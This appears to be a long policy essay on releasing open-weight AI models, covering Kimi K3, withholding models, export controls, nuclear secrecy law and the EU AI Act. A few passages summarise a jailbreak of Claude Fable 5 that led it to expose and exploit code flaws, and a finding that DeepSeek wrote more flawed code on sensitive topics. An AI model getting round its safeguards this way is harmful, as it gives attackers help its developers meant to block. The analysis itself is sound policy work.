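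Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it could not fully exploit any of the Chrome flaws, unlike the best closed models. Those models also completed the simulated network attack far more reliably, in six or seven of ten attempts. After Moonshot's release, a company could therefore still have kept a scarce ability out of circulation by withholding a model that was good at exploiting browsers, but not by withholding one that was good at building websites.

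Few people can run Kimi K3 themselves, because Moonshot recommends a system with at least 64 AI chips. Most users will therefore rent access from companies that host the model. These companies can monitor customers and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. But if one host rejects a customer, the customer can try another, and a government or a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent the chips.

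### Distillation and chips

American officials say Moonshot did not catch up on its own. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, he also alleged Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to American export controls. The House Homeland Security Committee was more cautious about the distillation, saying in a release that Moonshot "may have" run a covert platform for large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA warned of large-scale distillation by Chinese companies.

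If the allegation is true, it complicates the claim that withholding is pointless. That claim assumes that competitors work independently, as the mathematicians who rediscovered GCHQ's ciphers did. But a developer that sells access to a closed model may be helping a competitor build an open model that makes the same capability freely available. The developer could slow the competitor by detecting fake accounts or selling access to fewer people.

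The Decoder suggests that distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a company that copied Claude's answers would collect many about programming but few about exploiting software. On this view, a developer can keep a dangerous ability scarce by having its model refuse to demonstrate it, even while the model's other abilities spread. This is speculative, because Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and one model is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

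### Who withholding delays

An average lag does not show who has to wait. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal a model's weights or distil it, whereas a small hospital has to wait until someone publishes a similar model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of this problem. A developer already has a dual-use AI model and can choose among four policies:

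- Offer it only through a service or to approved users.
- Give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later.
- Publish the weights now, with safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- Publish the weights now with minimal restrictions.

If a developer withholds a model, sophisticated adversaries look for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly act only if a model is easy to get. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, also look for substitutes but may have fewer ways of finding them.

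Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a random time, with a constant rate λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model has usefulness q to a group, the capability that immediate publication adds for that group, measured t years later, is:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

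His example assumes that sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, an adversary has a 39 percent chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender has a 50 percent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publication therefore adds more to the defenders' capability than to the sophisticated adversaries'. Opportunistic attackers have a rate close to zero, so they gain nearly the full value of q.

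The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. It can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders do, but publication still adds slightly more to the adversaries' capability than to the defenders' because the model is five times as useful for attack.

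To compare the four policies, Commey calculates the total welfare, W, that each would produce:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b(t) is the benefit at time t, including privacy and competition, and H(t) is the harm from attacks. The integral adds up the difference from the release decision onwards, and the discount rate ρ makes later years count for less. The last term, I, is a one-time penalty for irreversible losses, such as those that arise because published weights cannot be recalled. Harm grows faster than the adversaries' advantage over defenders, so one large advantage is worse than several small ones.

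With Commey's main set of numbers, the best policy is to give defenders the model first, with a welfare score of −1.07. Publishing immediately with safeguards is close behind at −1.11. Permanent restriction scores −1.46 and publishing with minimal restrictions −1.96. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison matters. The best head start for defenders was 1.72 years, but Commey says not to treat this as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

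He then tried 2,048 other combinations of inputs. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, restriction in 18 percent and minimal restrictions in 7 percent. Restriction did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated adversaries were slow to find substitutes. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed with the range of inputs. Restriction's share rose to 32 percent when Commey widened the range and fell to 8 percent when he narrowed it.

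He chose the inputs for illustration, and the real waiting times are unknown, so the model cannot show whether a company should publish a particular set of weights. It does show that "others will publish" is an incomplete argument, because an amateur with no substitute loses a great deal when a company withholds its weights, even though a state agency that already has a substitute loses little.

The assumption that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently also fits Kimi K3 poorly. Moonshot's publication of the weights made them available to spies, criminals and hospitals on the same day. Commey acknowledges that his model leaves out such shared shocks. Withholding a model mainly restrains people with few other options, and it restrains them much less once a competitor publishes a substitute, so the lag matters most for what defenders can do in the meantime.

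### What defenders can do in five months

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In a 2025 essay she argued that governments cannot keep a given AI capability from spreading for long, because the cost of matching it falls quickly. But the first model to have the capability is usually expensive and controlled by a few companies, so society gets some warning. She wanted governments to use that time to prepare instead of trying to stop the spread indefinitely.

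An example with invented numbers shows why preparation matters. A developer has a model that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, and a competitor will publish an equally capable one in five months. The 1,000 vulnerable hospitals can together repair 100 systems a month once they start using such a model. Once a model is public, attackers break into 2 percent of the unrepaired hospitals each month.

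If the developer publishes now, attackers break into 20 hospitals in the first month, 18 in the second and so on until the repairs are finished, for a total of 110. If it gives the model only to the hospitals, they can repair 500 systems before the competitor publishes. Attackers then break into 10 hospitals in the sixth month and 30 in total. If the hospitals do nothing until the competitor publishes, attackers still break into 110, but the break-ins start five months later.

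| Policy | Break-ins if no attacker has a similar tool yet | Break-ins if a few attackers already have one |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 110 | 110 |
| Withhold, and hospitals use the time | 30 | 50 |
| Withhold, and hospitals do nothing | 110, starting five months later | 135 |

The last column covers the case where a few well-equipped attackers can break into 0.5 percent of the unrepaired hospitals each month during the five months. Withholding is then worse than publishing if the hospitals do nothing, because the delay only gives these attackers more time. It is still much better if the hospitals have access to the model and use it.

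Commey gives a formula for the chance that a typical defender finishes in time. If μ is the rate at which defenders put protections in place, λ the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years, the chance is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In his main example, defenders take an average of about five months. With a five-month head start, the formula gives a 55 percent chance that a defender finishes before the adversary gets a substitute or the weights become public. If defenders take an average of two years, the chance falls to 16 percent.

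It is uncertain how quickly real defenders repair flaws, even when they find them as quickly as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes the most urgent to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey points out that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws. Without such figures, a developer can't show that its restraint is making anyone safer, even if the open-weight lag is long.

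### Foreign militaries

Governments also worry that published weights help rival states. The NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of its report on open weights, explains that an army can run the model on its own computers, even with poor network connections, and adapt it for tasks such as recognizing targets or processing intelligence. Publication can also weaken export controls on chips, since the army gets a model that is already trained.

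In the best-known case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models into a tool called ChatBIT. They intended it to gather and process intelligence and to help with military decisions. The case is better evidence of military interest than of military benefit, because the researchers used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for training a language model, and it is unclear how useful the tool was.

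Keeping weights private does not completely prevent foreign governments from using a model. Hackers linked to several states have used ChatGPT, although OpenAI could close their accounts. The NTIA said it did not know how much open models added to military research in rival countries, or how open models compared with those countries' own.

The argument has changed since then, because Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest open models. China's army would gain little from an American open model weaker than Kimi K3, but it would gain more from the weights of a model like Claude Mythos, which has abilities that Kimi K3 lacks. The military argument against open release is therefore strongest for the most advanced models and weak for those China can already match.

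### Influence and dependence on Chinese models

The main argument for a state to support publishing is that widely used open models bring influence. Countries without a leading AI company often build on someone else's weights. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, which Rakuten launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's main national model uses Alibaba's Qwen.

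American advocates of openness fear that China will gain influence over technical standards and the political assumptions in other countries' software. The NTIA made the same argument for American open models, which it thought could strengthen alliances and help the United States set international norms.

Some evidence suggests that a model's weights carry political content. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. This happened even in English and with downloaded weights. Users can retrain a model to remove such biases, but they have to find them first.

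Congress worries more about influence over American companies. On 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American use of Chinese open models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses Alibaba models in customer support, and the delivery company DoorDash uses several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on a Moonshot model. The report argues that Beijing uses low prices and government support to make other countries depend on Chinese AI. Its recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and supporting American open models.

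Cost is a large part of the appeal. Uren (2026) notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* the report's finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the unit of text by which companies charge. In August, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This is an imperfect measure of national use because it leaves out companies that run open models on their own computers and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

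The report has weaker evidence of harm than of use. It did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information at any of the three companies. Uren finds its account of security risks "a bit handwavy", since any AI model may have flaws that tests miss. He is more worried that American developers will lose the market to cheaper competitors.

The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned topics such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. But the institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state planted a backdoor. It also notes that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model in CAISI's tests, so openness does not by itself make a model easy to hijack. Chris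 McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Rogin and Frankel that the problem with China's open models was "that they're Chinese", not that they were open.

Dependence on downloaded weights is also weaker than dependence on a service. Beijing could not switch off the copies Airbnb uses, although it could stop Alibaba from publishing better ones. A company can keep using its old model while it looks for a replacement. This makes the argument somewhat less urgent, but models improve so quickly that few companies would want to keep an old one for long.

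Even if dependence is a serious problem, it does not justify publishing every American model. Airbnb needs a cheap model that answers customers well, but it doesn't need one that can break into a browser. The case for publishing is stronger for ordinary models than for the most dangerous ones, although ordinary and dangerous abilities are hard to separate in programming.

### Beijing's second thoughts

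The claim that others will publish if one developer holds back relies heavily on Chinese companies continuing to release open models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Some observers took this as a promise of continued openness, but Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi called for security and controllability in the same speech. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance these goals with openness.

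Officials had already discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls that could cover some of the most advanced models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that one proposed threshold is two trillion parameters. Kimi K3 exceeds it, with 2.8 trillion. The commerce ministry said the controls would be limited and that most AI technology could still leave the country.

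Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They had reason to worry about misuse as well as the government. In October, CrowdStrike researchers said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries.

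Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so. This strengthens the argument about dependence, because companies that rely on new Chinese models could lose access to them. It also weakens the argument that American restraint is pointless. If Chinese developers hold back their most dangerous models, an American company that does the same could delay the spread of dangerous capabilities for longer than the past lag suggests.

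Such restraint would be fragile, since a single capable developer in either country could end it by publishing. But developers who expect others to publish have less reason to hold back, so predicting that restraint will fail can make failure more likely. Visible restraint by one company may encourage others to hold back. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April, months before the Chinese companies reduced their models' hacking abilities, although the threat of export controls probably influenced those companies more than Anthropic's example did.

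### Scheduled American releases

The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank that favours competition in AI, proposes a way for the United States to compete in open models without publishing its most dangerous ones. The leading American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Under the proposal, a developer that accepted this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

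The release schedule matters because companies plan their products around the models they expect to have. The United States has open models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron, but the Manhattan Institute says American releases are voluntary and irregular. It thinks regular releases would also lower prices, since any company with enough servers can host an open model and compete for customers.

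GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short hacking tasks four months after Opus 4.6's release. Publishing the weights of Opus 4.6 at that point would probably have added little to the hacking skills anyone could already download, while giving American companies an alternative to GLM. A developer that always waited until open models caught up would add less risk than one that published immediately.

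UK AISI's estimate covers only hacking, so an old model could still be ahead of open ones in biology. Developers who released old models would also be giving away expensive work. The Manhattan Institute accepts that a released model must be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to a company's intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions.

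A fixed schedule could also conflict with the risk evaluations. If a model failed its evaluation shortly before the release date, the developer would have to miss the date or persuade the evaluators to accept the model. Missing the date would disappoint companies that had planned around the release, and some might turn to a Chinese model. The developer could keep to the schedule by publishing a smaller or older model, but that would help only if the model was still good enough for those companies.

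## How the law treats the release of model weights

American developers generally do not need the government's permission to publish a model's weights, but two older bodies of law might restrict publication. The Atomic Energy Act could make a model secret if it contains nuclear weapons information, and export-control law could require a licence before a model reaches foreigners.

### When a model might be born secret

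Zhang and Henderson think a chatbot that tells a user how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the instructions together from public sources. They rely on the 1979 case against *The Progressive*, in which the government argued that a new combination of public facts could itself be secret. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could use a subpoena to examine a model's outputs if either suspected it of revealing nuclear secrets.

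On one account, model weights might be born secret if they hold nuclear information that the public can retrieve. The secrecy would begin when training put the information there, and it might cover the whole model or only the weights that encode the information. If the developer could prevent the model from revealing it, perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

Zhang and Henderson treat open and closed models differently because a closed developer can filter out dangerous answers, while someone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. The same weights could therefore be lawful to keep on a company's servers but unlawful to post online.

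The Act's criminal penalties for outsiders also require proof of what the person intended or had reason to believe. Zhang and Henderson think the government could meet this requirement. As they read the 1979 decision, Judge Warren assumed the magazine had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the article might do harm. A prosecutor could also quote AI developers' public warnings about nuclear risks. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it was substantially closer than a year earlier to models that posed real risks in this area.

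Zhang and Henderson suggest that the Atomic Energy Act may already bar states from making their own rules on nuclear information, though it would not affect state rules on biological weapons or hacking. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers liable if their models led to mass casualties, including from nuclear weapons, but the governor vetoed it.

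### Whether the argument would succeed

It is unclear what it means for weights to contain a secret. A weights file is a long list of numbers, and nobody can read a bomb design in it. If a short prompt reliably produced the secret dimensions of a warhead part, the file would work much like an encrypted document, and encrypting a secret does not make it public. But a model might instead have learned ordinary physics and work out the design when asked. A physics textbook is not secret just because a student like John Aristotle Phillips can use it to design a bomb. The argument that weights contain a secret is therefore stronger for a model that has memorized the secret than for one that can reason its way to it. A tester who sees only the answers may be unable to tell which has happened. Zhang and Henderson accept that AI systems that can do their own research raise an unsettled question about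 when combining information creates a secret.

Their suggestion that only some of the weights might be secret is also hard to apply, because a model's knowledge of a subject is usually spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. Igor Shilov and colleagues tested a technique in 2025 that steers suspect material into one set of weights, which might make the separation possible. But a developer that could identify the secret weights could also delete them before release.

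The distinction between open and closed models is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines Restricted Data by its subject, not by how well anyone guards it. A warhead drawing is still Restricted Data when it is in a safe. On this reading, weights that contain a secret design would be Restricted Data even behind a perfect filter, and a closed developer could get into legal trouble by sharing them with engineers who had no security clearance. If the weights' status depended on the filter, it would change every time a user found a way round it. It makes more sense to say that the weights are secret whether the model is open or closed, but that only publication discloses them to everyone, which would be worse for closed developers than Zhang and Henderson suggest.

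A private developer has one procedural protection. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and neither is publicly known to have done this for an AI model. Such a determination could also backfire, since foreign governments that heard of it would know which model to examine, much as the 1979 lawsuit confirmed that Morland's article was worth reading.

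The intent requirement is probably a bigger obstacle than Zhang and Henderson imply. Warren was only deciding whether to block an article temporarily, and sending someone to prison requires much stronger proof of their state of mind. A general warning that advanced models might one day help bomb-makers is weak evidence that a company knew a particular model contained a particular secret. Using such warnings as evidence would also give developers a reason not to look for nuclear risks, or at least not to write about them.

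Developers could also object that a ban on publishing weights violates the First Amendment. Judges have disagreed about whether encryption code is mainly speech or mainly a tool, and weights look more like a tool because almost nobody reads them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. To treat weights as Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, the government would have to argue that they convey information, which is also the developer's best argument that they are speech.

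No court appears to have decided whether weights can be Restricted Data, and Warren's ruling does not bind other judges. The legal risk is remote for almost all developers, but serious for one that publishes a model knowing it can reproduce a secret warhead design. A small developer may not know which group it is in, because only people with clearances can check whether an answer is both correct and secret. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to publish clear thresholds and set up a testing process that does not depend on private contacts with a few large companies. They also wonder whether restricting information is the right approach if models can reconstruct nuclear secrets for an average person. They mention concentrating instead on later steps, which for a bomb would include getting the plutonium.

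### Why published weights escape export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern most dual-use exports from the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations exclude software that is already widely available, an exception that reflects First Amendment values. Posting a file on a public website can be enough to qualify it for the exception. A company might therefore need a licence to email a controlled file to one customer in Beijing, but not to post it online for anyone to download.

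A control on open weights would be hard to design, though the lack of one looks perverse. Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. Even then, one approved person could defeat the control by reposting the file. The control would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

The Biden administration tried to control closed weights instead. In January 2025 BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the category covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would need about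 290 days to reach that total. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, and BIS would have refused applications by default.

BIS chose to control weights because, it noted, the basic designs of AI models and the code that supports them are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. The rule was an attempt to keep foreigners from obtaining one part of a born-open technology. It also covered some foreign models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* explains that closed weights trained abroad could fall under American rules if the developer used a facility built around American AI chips.

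The exemption for open weights fits poorly with the reasons BIS gave for controlling model weights. BIS feared that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and that thieves would obtain weights even in friendly countries. Publishing the weights would make them available to both groups. The exemption is easier to defend if the best open models are well behind the closed ones, because controlling closed weights then protects a real lead.

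Companies never had to comply. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. But the announcement did not change the regulations, and the worldwide control on closed weights stayed in the federal code for another eighteen months. The National Law Review found it still there in July 2026, and reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded in May that the announcement was itself a rule that the administration should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally removed the category on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

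### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the same administration used export controls to take two hosted models offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later it received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for selected customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

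The order did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time. An American address or credit card does not show that someone is American. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the method was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The law firm Steptoe's account is slightly more worrying, because it says that in one case the model also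 showed how someone could exploit a flaw. On ChinaTalk's podcast *Emergency Pod*, the host said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the administration about jailbreaks the day before the letter.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it conceded that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

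Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme concern about national security. Anthropic had reason to suspect an attack. The president had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its technology, and a court had temporarily blocked parts of the government's action in March.

Senior Anthropic executives then negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. Fortune (2026) reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns. On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners, who could then use Mythos 5 again. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security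 commitments. Fable came back the next day with a new safety filter that the department's AI laboratory had tested. In July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions.

The terms of the settlement are only partly public. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, especially those about access by foreigners. If the new filter was the main change, the department started with a rule about nationality and ended up regulating the model's safety.

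The order also affected other companies. Around the same time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organizations that the White House had approved, and said this should not become the norm. At a summit lunch in June, President Macron of France warned President Trump and the heads of both companies about the damage the United States would do if it could "turn off the switch" overnight.

Because Anthropic kept control of Fable, the government could order it switched off. Nobody could have done this to an open-weight model. The order did not affect GLM 5.2, which appeared in mid-June under a licence that lets anyone copy it. A foreign company choosing between the two kinds of model now has another reason to prefer open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw them.

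### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone in Paris sends Fable a question, the model's weights stay on a server and only the answer goes abroad. The Commerce Department had to stretch the meaning of its rules in several places to treat this as an export.

The letter used a procedure that lets BIS tell one company privately that it needs a licence. As Harvard Law Review explains, the provision the department cited deals with military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China. But the order covered foreigners from every country, including allies, and did not specify which military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. The department also cited a law on temporary controls for emerging technology.

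For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the idea of a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law can treat this as an export to China. But a deemed export requires a release of the technology or its source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

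The government's best reply is that distillation can transfer much of Fable's ability to a competitor's model, so access might amount to a slow release. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The comparison is fair, but distillation may now be a much more practical way to copy a product than that kind of reverse engineering ever was.

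Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the broader argument for the government that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason for Congress to cover hosted models, but a weaker reason to think the present wording already covers them.

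The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested treating individual answers as exports. If Fable gave a foreign engineer information needed to build a controlled centrifuge part, that answer might be controlled technology. This approach avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify requiring a licence only for such answers, while the June order covered every request, including requests for recipes.

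A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department dropped the licence requirement a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to decide the question. BIS could presumably send another such letter at any time.

Sending someone a model's weights is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review. A developer that sends closed weights to ten vetted foreign researchers is therefore more clearly exporting something than one that lets the whole world use the model through a website. The exception for published software protects a developer that gives the weights to everyone. So current law is most restrictive when a developer shares weights with a few carefully chosen foreigners, although BIS could demand a licence only if a control covered the model or it had sent the developer a letter.

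### The controls that remain after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Published weights are no longer a chokepoint. The most obvious candidate is the chips used to train the next model.

American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026).

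BIS issued a rule on such remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The main features are these:

- The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits TechCrunch with working out that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
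- Data centres that work together count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between linked sites.
- The rule covers chips that are already abroad if their use changes. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Systems that only recommend products or content to users, as online shops do, are exempt if the exporter reports them.

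Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train or supply models for the restricted companies, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by having a foreign partner rent the chips and hand over the finished model.

The rule cannot undo the release of Kimi K3, and it will not do much to stop people from running it. If the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running it are comparable to H100s, a Chinese company could rent enough for eleven copies and stay under the limit. The rule could do more to hinder training. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If a developer loses access to that much computing power, its next open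 model may come later or be weaker. But the developer can still use chips inside China, buy Chinese ones or buy smuggled ones.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. The rule still seems easier to defend than the June order on Fable, because an AI chip in Malaysia is a physical object that someone exported, and BIS has long set conditions on how buyers use such objects.

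### From the NTIA's advice to the testing exemption

The federal government has considered restricting open weights directly and has so far declined. In July 2024 the NTIA advised President Biden that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but it did not rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare that evidence with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if the signs appeared. The plan to keep monitoring the risks still applies, but the conclusion about the evidence is out of date because it predates Claude Mythos and the open models that can attack a simulated network without help.

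In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. At a closed meeting on 4 August, White House officials told American AI companies that open-weight models from their Chinese rivals would not be subject to this testing, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Straits Times, which carried the report, describes the decision as an exemption for open-weight models in general. The exact terms are uncertain because the framework was not public at the time and the administration was considering keeping it private.

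The exemption has a practical justification, since a voluntary programme cannot compel Moonshot or DeepSeek to take part, and officials wanted to encourage American open models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" to play and that a compulsory regime would stifle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. The decision was a setback for Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory tests for both open and closed models.

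As a safety policy, though, the exemption is backwards, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can correct afterwards. Government bodies can still test open models. CAISI examined Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published the weights, but it could only report what it found.

### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a statute and is stricter than American policy on open models, which consists mostly of executive decisions. The Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. It neither forbids publishing weights nor requires a licence for it.

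The Act partly exempts open models. Developers must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. This does not apply if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training data.

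The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the January 2025 American export rule.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
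| Testing for and reducing systemic risks | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The European Commission interprets "free and open-source" narrowly. Its 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit use to research or set a maximum number of users, so a licence like the one for Meta's Llama 3.2 would not qualify.

The duty to reduce systemic risks is much harder to meet with an open model, because the developer has to do nearly all the work before release. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would stop the developer from offering the model in Europe but would not delete copies people have already downloaded. The threat of a fine could still influence a company with European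 customers before it publishes, but it has little effect on an anonymous group that posts an altered version.

### Proposals to treat AI like nuclear information

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, claims Biden administration officials told him that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He described the meetings, which took place in 2024, in a podcast interview with the journalist Bari Weiss that December.

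Andreessen did not name the officials, and he had supported Donald Trump in that year's election. The administration's published documents suggest otherwise, since the NTIA's advice and the January 2025 export rule both left open weights unrestricted. An official may well have made such a remark, but that would not make it a policy. Ordinary classification powers do not cover research that the government neither owns nor controls, so the administration would have needed a law like the Atomic Energy Act to carry it out. The mathematics in question was also already in textbooks.

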